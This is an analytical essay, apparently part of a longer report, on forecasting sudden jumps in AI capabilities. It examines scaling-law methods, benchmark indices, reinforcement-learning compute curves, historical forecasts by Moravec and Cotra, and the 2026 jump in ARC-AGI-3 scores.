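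The law also can't date a future jump on its own, because it predicts one of a model's scores from its other scores, which requires a trained model. A forecaster must first predict the model's quality from compute, and the constants for that step differ between model families. Ruan and colleagues found that predicting from compute within a single family usually took at least five models. Even then, the results were unreliable. Alibaba's Qwen1.5 and Meta's OPT each gave accurate predictions on one task and poor ones on another.

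Later work extends the idea, and *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses it to estimate missing scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 77% of the scores missing. This saves testing costs but doesn't help predict when a future model will arrive. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) is more useful for forecasting jumps, because it estimates the upper limit of what models reach after further training and checks whether that limit stays stable over time. A new method should shift that limit, but only once someone has used it. The paper also cites earlier findings that training on test-like tasks can make scores look more predictable than they are.

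### Abilities that no current model shows

Observational laws work best when some models already score slightly above chance, because if every model scores at chance, there is no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues got around this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) by fine-tuning weak models, or training them further on examples of the task. The fine-tuned models started to succeed at a lower level of general quality than models given only a few examples in the prompt, and more training examples lowered that level further.

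The method measures a model's quality by its loss L, the error in predicting text, in units called nats. For any task, it assumes that performance stays flat until the loss falls below some point E and then improves in a straight line:

performance = A·max(E − L, 0) + B.

The point E depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples, as

E = k·(log D)^α + c.

The forecaster fine-tunes weak models on different amounts of data, fits all the constants jointly, and then sets D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting E is the loss at which models should start to succeed without fine-tuning.

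Snell and colleagues fitted the law to partly trained versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks they tried, the predicted E was within 0.1 nats of the true value. They then removed the better versions of the small model to test how far ahead the method worked. The table converts their results into years.

| Benchmark | Compute ahead | At 4.1-fold a year | At 1.3-fold a year |
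|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 4.3 times | 1.0 year | 5.6 years |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 3.9 times | 1.0 year | 5.2 years |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times | 0.6 years | 3.2 years |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times | 0.5 years | 2.4 years |

A year's warning would be valuable, but the margin for success was generous, since a prediction counted as correct if it fell within 0.1 nats. By Hoffmann's formula for language models, lowering the loss by that much from its level at 10^22 FLOP takes about five times the compute. A prediction could therefore count as correct even if its error was larger than the whole distance it was meant to cover. The errors were well below 0.1 nats when all the small-model versions were included, so the generous margin is a bigger problem for the longest-range predictions.

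All four tests were also on abilities that larger models were known to have. The researchers then applied their law to a task that no model in the series could do: APPS, a set of hard programming problems of which even the largest Llama 2 model solved only 0.16%. The law predicted that Llama 2 would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). Meta never built a Llama 2 model that large, so nobody can check the prediction. The prediction also assumes that the training data stays the same, and Llama 2's data reportedly contained relatively little code. In another test, the law correctly predicted that models trained on a better dataset would start to succeed on MMLU sooner, so changing the data can make a jump happen earlier.

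OpenAI has made much longer forecasts for an ability that was already visible in small models. According to Snell and colleagues, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from models with a thousandth of the compute. At 4.1-fold growth a year, compute takes nearly five years to increase that much. An ability is evidently far easier to extrapolate once it has appeared.

Researchers disagree about how many abilities appear abruptly. Ruan and colleagues think many jumps look sudden because earlier studies tested only about five models across a huge range of sizes. When they tested dozens of models, they found steep but smooth curves. Snell and colleagues found a flat stretch followed by a rise on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, even when they measured the probability a model gave to the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. Both groups could be right about different tasks. Forecasters have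 much the same trouble with a smooth curve that is too low to measure as with a true threshold.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) measures such low curves without fine-tuning. The method gives small models hints, measures how accuracy changes with model size and the amount of help, and extrapolates to large models with no hints. The main results leave out benchmarks where even the largest model in a series scored zero without hints, so they show how well the method predicts an ability that did appear but give little evidence of how often it would predict one that didn't appear.

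A similar test could help with reasoning models, since reinforcement learning needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. But it wouldn't show how much the training then improves the model.

### A single scale for models and benchmarks

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many benchmarks into one long scale, which Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index. They gave every model an ability and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope, related by

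score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)).

When ability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. A steep slope means that the questions are of similar difficulty, so a model that can answer some of them can soon answer most. The data were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit used neither release dates nor training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores. To fix the units, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 of 2.65. (The published index rescales these numbers.)

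The best models' ability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The next table shows how this steady rise would look on two benchmarks with invented slopes.

| Time | Ability minus difficulty | Score with a slope of 3 | Score with a slope of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before the midpoint | −1.10 | 4% | 0.1% |
| One year before | −0.55 | 16% | 4% |
| Midpoint | 0 | 50% | 50% |
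| One year after | 0.55 | 84% | 96% |

On the second benchmark, the score rises from 4% to 96% in two years without any unusual change in the models. A jump on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a new method. Someone who knew the benchmark's difficulty and slope could have predicted the jump without knowing anything about methods.

A forecast would be most useful when a benchmark is new and almost every model fails it, but that is also when its difficulty is hardest to estimate. The scores show that the benchmark is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues suspect that their scale overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, in which case forecasts based on it would put the date when models solve them too late.

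They tested the formula by hiding a tenth of the scores at a time and predicting them from the rest. The mean squared error was 0.0098, so a typical prediction was wrong by about 10 percentage points. A simpler formula, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, did equally well. The hidden scores belonged to models and benchmarks already in the data, so predictions about future models should be less accurate.

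A second formula connects the scale to compute:

ability = k·ln(training compute) + b,

where b measures the quality of a model's algorithms and data. Three generations of Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. At 4.1-fold growth, extra compute then adds about 0.24 units a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that improvements in b add another 0.30, which brings the total to 0.54, almost exactly the observed trend. The close match is partly luck, because k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 and the implied annual saving in compute from better algorithms was anywhere from 1-fold to 50-fold.

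The forecast date depends heavily on assumptions about algorithms. Without better algorithms, raising ability by one unit, roughly the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5, would take 380 times the compute. That would take 4.2 years if compute grew 4.1-fold a year. At the full trend of 0.55 units a year, which includes algorithmic progress, it would take 1.8 years.

Reducing a model to one number also hides differences between companies' models. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that required recognising places from images. A method that helps with only some skills, as reasoning training did, can therefore cause a large jump on one benchmark while raising a model's general score much less. The trend can also change, and a line drawn through the best models of September 2024 would have been somewhat too low over the following year.

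Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how quickly the scale would reveal such a change. The scale detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two or three months. But it also gave false alarms in 38% of the simulations with no acceleration, so it is more useful for deciding when to look more closely than for establishing that a breakthrough has happened.

### Curves for reinforcement learning

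Once someone has shown that a form of reinforcement learning works, the next question is how much further it will go with more compute. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, modelled a language model's success rate during such training as

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B).

R0 is the success rate at the start and A is the ceiling it approaches. Cmid is the compute at which training has achieved half the possible gain, and B sets how quickly the curve rises. The S-shaped curve fitted more reliably than the power laws researchers use for pre-training. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Every 100 training steps, Khatri and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They usually ignored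 the first 1,500 GPU-hours when fitting the curve.

The ceiling is hard to estimate from early results. The table compares two invented runs that both start at 20%. The first has a ceiling of 60%, a Cmid of 10,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1. The second has a ceiling of 80%, a Cmid of about 20,300 GPU-hours and a B of 0.89.

| GPU-hours | Run with a 60% ceiling | Run with an 80% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
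| 2,500 | 28% | 28% |
| 5,000 | 33% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 41% |
| 40,000 | 52% | 59% |
| 160,000 | 58% | 72% |

For the first 10,000 hours, the runs differ by less than a percentage point, which noise could easily hide. A group that stopped there could predict the score at 20,000 hours quite well but would have little idea what score training would eventually reach.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports this caution. It compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler one in which success rises by a fixed amount each time compute doubles. Both curves explained over 99% of the variation in the runs used to fit them, because most groups run out of compute before the curve levels off. Extrapolation was highly reliable up to twice the compute for maths, but less so for coding and planning, where training was noisier. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, it doubles in about six months, so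 a forecast that reaches one doubling ahead gives about six months' warning. Compute for reinforcement learning has sometimes grown much faster, as it did between o1 and o3, which shortens the warning.

A curve for one base model also doesn't apply to another. According to the same survey, a larger model in Khatri's experiments surpassed the final result of an 8-billion-parameter model after using a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. Forecasters therefore have to predict both which base models will be available and how much compute companies will spend on training them further.

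### Methods without a curve

These tools extrapolate the performance of methods that someone has already tried, so they can't forecast the effect of a method that doesn't exist yet. Before chain-of-thought prompting, a forecaster could have plotted how language models scored on school maths when they answered directly. Even a perfect extrapolation of that curve would have predicted 17% for a model like Llama 2 70B, 44 points below what the formulas above give with written reasoning.

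A broad index partly avoids this problem because its past growth already includes the effects of many unforeseen inventions. If new methods keep arriving at the same average pace, the trend will be about right even if nobody predicts the individual methods. A method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of ten adds 0.39 units under the formula for ability, or about eight months of ordinary growth. But forecasters can't use the trend to predict which method will come next, or in which year.

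Forecasting models can also leave out methods whose value depends on scale. *GATE*, for example, combines hardware and algorithms into a single quantity called effective compute, which, according to its documentation, does not capture such methods.

The best remedy is probably to look for methods that already work in a small way, train each at several sizes, and estimate how likely each is to succeed and when. Diffusion models and reinforcement learning for reasoning could both have been on such a list years before they succeeded. But STaR's results levelled off after a few rounds of training, so an S-shaped curve fitted to them would probably have put the ceiling far too low.

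## Forecasts from input trends checked against what happened

Moravec began forecasting human-level AI from hardware trends in the 1970s. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec, who was trying to give a computer stereo vision, thought the machines were far too slow. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how his estimates changed.

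| When he made the estimate | Speed of a brain (operations per second) | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, built with the effort of a weapons laboratory | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

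The first figure came from counting switching operations in the brain, and the later ones from the retina. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimates that the retina makes a million detections of edges or movement ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain.

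The predicted dates moved later mostly because the budget shrank. Moravec's 1974 chart showed the price of a transistor falling a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, cutting the budget from a few billion dollars to $1,000 adds about 32 years, and raising the compute requirement a hundredfold adds ten. Together, these two changes account for nearly all of the 45 years between the first date and the last.

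Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. The H800, the chip that DeepSeek priced at $2 an hour, can do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, ten times his final figure for the brain. But the intelligence he predicted didn't arrive when the hardware did. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Apple computers into a machine that cost about $6 million and passed 10^13 operations a second, his threshold from the mid-1980s. Moravec notes that robotics researchers couldn't use such machines, but they probably wouldn't have known what to run on them.

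His figure also covers the compute needed to run a mind but not to train one. At 10^14 operations a second, a person's brain would perform 5.7×10^22 operations by age 18. OpenAI used about five times as many to train GPT-3 in 2020, and GPT-3 was far from matching an adult's general abilities.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra wrote a report for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy that estimated the compute needed to train human-level AI as well as to run it. She assumed that researchers would scale up methods broadly like those of 2020, and made several guesses at how much compute training would then need. Some started from the brain's computing speed and varied how far ahead the AI had to plan, from seconds to years. The largest was an estimate of all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. She weighted these guesses and calculated when the largest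 training runs would reach each one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a commentary on the dispute that followed, her report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026, compares Cotra's assumptions with later data. She expected effective compute, which combines hardware and algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but the newer estimate is 10.7-fold. Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly close. However, she expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and the newer estimate is about threefold a year.

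Her main source for algorithms, the study by Hernandez and Brown, implies an improvement of 68% a year. She used a lower figure because the study's image-recognition task was narrow and researchers could optimise for it directly. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on the other main parts.

Suppose training runs in 2020 were twelve orders of magnitude short of the compute needed, the rough gap that Astral Codex Ten gives. Under the feasible-date formula, closing that gap would take 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth (until 2042) but 12 years at 10.7-fold (until 2032). John Crox found a similar shift, from 2043 to 2030, when he put the newer estimates into an updated version of Tom Davidson's model.

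However, the threefold figure for algorithms is uncertain too. With the 2.1-fold rate from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the same formula gives 2034. Astral Codex Ten concludes that Cotra's date was about twenty years too late, but it compares her forecast with newer forecasts, because the event itself hasn't clearly happened.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that calculations of this kind can't date the arrival of AI at all. The essay consists of imagined conversations, beginning with a Moravec who expects strong AI in about 2010. (By Moravec's own account, his forecast at the time was for cheap machines in 2020 to 2030.)

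Yudkowsky argued that the compute AI needs depends on the method, which nobody knows until someone finds it. He thought the brain's total computation was no guide, because a brain and a computer program use computation so differently. In his view, people can often tell that a technology will come eventually, as some did with flight and nuclear weapons, but they can rarely date it more than a couple of years ahead. He also expected researchers to find a new method before brute force became affordable, so he thought Cotra's dates were too late.

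Cotra's defenders replied that her model gives a rough upper bound, because if scaling up existing methods would be enough by 2052, a better method can only bring the date forward. This is a fair reply, but the bound depends on the assumption that existing methods would be enough with that much compute. Yudkowsky agreed that the reply had some merit but still thought the estimate gave very little information about the date.

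So far, Yudkowsky has been closer on the speed of progress, since AI has advanced faster than Cotra's central forecast implied. Cotra has been closer on its source. Astral Codex Ten argues that the speed came mostly from existing methods, without the change of paradigm that Yudkowsky expected. The case histories do fit Yudkowsky's narrower point about dates, because a forecaster who knew only the hardware thresholds couldn't have predicted how long after them each breakthrough would come. The lag was about seven years for AlexNet, on the central estimate, and perhaps one year for reasoning models.

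### A compute trend that broke

Compute growth is the best-measured part of these forecasts, but it can change abruptly too. In 2018, when the largest experiments had been doubling in size every 3.5 months, Greg Brockman of OpenAI told a congressional committee that he expected this to continue for five years. Carey thought private companies would run out of money after about four years.

Five more years of such growth would have multiplied AlphaGo Zero's compute about 145,000 times. In 2020, GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and a frontier run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 600 times as much as AlphaGo Zero did. Carey was right that the trend couldn't last, but it ended well before companies ran out of money. Anyone who had used the trend to predict when a breakthrough would arrive would have been years too early, even if they had known exactly how much compute it needed.

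### The acceleration of 2024

Reasoning models allow a more detailed test, because the results before and after them are well recorded. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose about 90% faster after April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. The length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by the testing organisation METR, also started to grow about 40% faster in October 2024.

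Reasoning models can't have caused a change in April exactly, because o1 came out five months later, but estimates of when a trend changed are imprecise. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve by how well each predicts later results. On three of four measures, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best. Those three measures lean towards maths and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, a set of machine-learning tasks with five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

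Epoch AI's trend lines from September 2026 rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, their line started about 4.7 points above the line for other models, or roughly nine months of progress at the slower rate. By June 2026 it was 18 points above an extension of that line. The steeper slope accounts for about three-quarters of that gap, so a forecaster who predicted o1's release date exactly but expected only a one-time gain would have missed most of the effect.

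Growth in training compute did not predict this faster trend. Epoch AI believes that GPT-5 was probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, which was released five months earlier, yet GPT-5 scores 150 on the index and GPT-4.5 scores 137.6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a formula linking ability to compute, and one unit of ability in that study equals about 24 points on the index. By that formula, an extra 8 points a year without a new method would have required the compute used in training runs to grow about 30-fold a year instead of fourfold.

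Other inputs would have been only slightly better predictors. The price-performance of AI chips began to improve quickly in mid-2024, too late to serve as a warning. Base models had probably been good enough for reasoning training since 2023, which shows that the method was possible but not that anyone was about to make it work. Compute for reinforcement learning changed the most, but companies published few figures on it.

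After o1 appeared, an outsider could have expected companies to scale up reinforcement learning unusually fast while it still used little of their compute. By the same reasoning, progress should slow once reinforcement learning uses a large share of that compute. Some forecasters expected the slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but the index showed no clear slowdown by September 2026.

Extending the index's own trend worked better than forecasting from inputs. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues projected that the best models would keep gaining 0.55 units a year. Starting from GPT-5's score, this gives an index of about 164 for September 2026, or between 161.5 and 167 given the uncertainty in the slope. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, scored 167.

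The same approach would have failed a year earlier. The trend line for models without reasoning doesn't reach 150 until mid-2027, almost two years after GPT-5 did. Like Yamashita's forecast for Go, such projections are useful while the trend lasts, but they don't predict when a new method will change it.

### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 jumped in 2026 while the index rose smoothly. The benchmark is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, whose rules and goal the player has to work out. When the organisation ARC Prize released it in March, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, the software that connects every company's models to the games in the same way.

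Epoch AI gave Opus 4.6 an index of 155.6 and Astra 167. On a logistic curve, the log-odds of the score p, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise linearly with the index. They rose from −5.3 for Opus 4.6 to 0.5 for Astra, a gain of 5.8 over 11.4 index points, or 0.51 per point.

Models released in between provide a check on this curve. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% for that model in July. On the curve, that score (log-odds of −0.84) corresponds to an index of about 164. Epoch AI puts Opus 5 at 161.6, with a 90% interval of 158.9 to 164.7. The index inferred from the curve is therefore 2 or 3 points too high, which is a small error in time, since the frontier gains that much in about two months. However, the curve predicts the score poorly, giving about 10% at an index of 161.6.

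The next table repeats the exercise for other models. Epoch AI's table of 1 September lists Opus 4.6 slightly lower, at 155.0. Using that value changes the slope to 0.48 but still gives 164 for a score of 30.16%. The scores of the April models come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from The Decoder.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Index | Score on the curve | Actual score |
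|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 155.0 | 0.5% (fitted) | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 155.9 | 0.8% | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 158.7 | 2.9% | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 157.7 | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 161.1 | 9% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 161.6 | 11% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 167 | 62.7% (fitted) | 62.7% |

The curve looks reasonable, but it uses Astra's result, and nobody knew the slope in March. If the slope had been 0.25 a point, a model would have needed another 21 points to reach 50%, or 18 months at 14 points a year. With a slope of 1, it would have taken less than five months. The April models didn't help to estimate the slope, because GPT-5.5 had a higher index than Opus 4.6 but a slightly lower score.

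The slope from an older benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, would have given a misleading forecast for ARC-AGI-3. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 5% for GPT-4o to 75.7% for OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, a result that ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet called surprising (quoted in Willison, 2024). The two models are about 18 index points apart, so the slope is roughly 0.22, although the index value for o3 is for a later release. This slope predicts a score of only 7% on ARC-AGI-3 for a model with Astra's index.

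A useful warning came only after scores had started to rise. A line through the results of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 predicts 39% at an index of 167. Replacing Opus 4.8 with Sol gives 57%, and replacing it with Opus 5 gives 94%. By late July, a forecaster could reasonably have expected a model at 167 to score above 50%. Epoch AI's trend line reaches 167 in mid-October, about six weeks after Astra's release. That is a good forecast, but it gives a few months' notice at most and required no information about compute.

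### How the scoring and software affect the jump

For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the median for people who completed it. A model can therefore finish a level without earning full credit. Because the score isn't the share of games solved, the logistic curve is only a convenient description. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even after it could solve the games, but Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels when it ran on a second harness, the Provider Adapter.

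That harness lets a model keep its hidden reasoning between steps and compresses long histories. At the same reasoning effort, it raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6%, a gain of 3.7 log-odds, which is almost two-thirds as large as the change from March to September. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for Sol in July. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's best result of 99.9% on the new harness with Sol's 7.8% on the standard one, which makes the jump look much larger than it was.

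Even the results on the Standard harness aren't perfectly comparable. ARC Prize changed its instructions to models in May and didn't retest the first six models because that would have cost about $40,000, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The organisation now explicitly invites models to carry notes forward, so the March score of 0.50% may be slightly too low as a baseline.

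No published forecast seems to have used compute, spending or base-model quality to predict when reasoning models would arrive or when scores on ARC-AGI-3 would jump. This may be partly because few people tried. Forecasters had little reason to try for ARC-AGI-3, which was less than six months old when Astra passed 60%.
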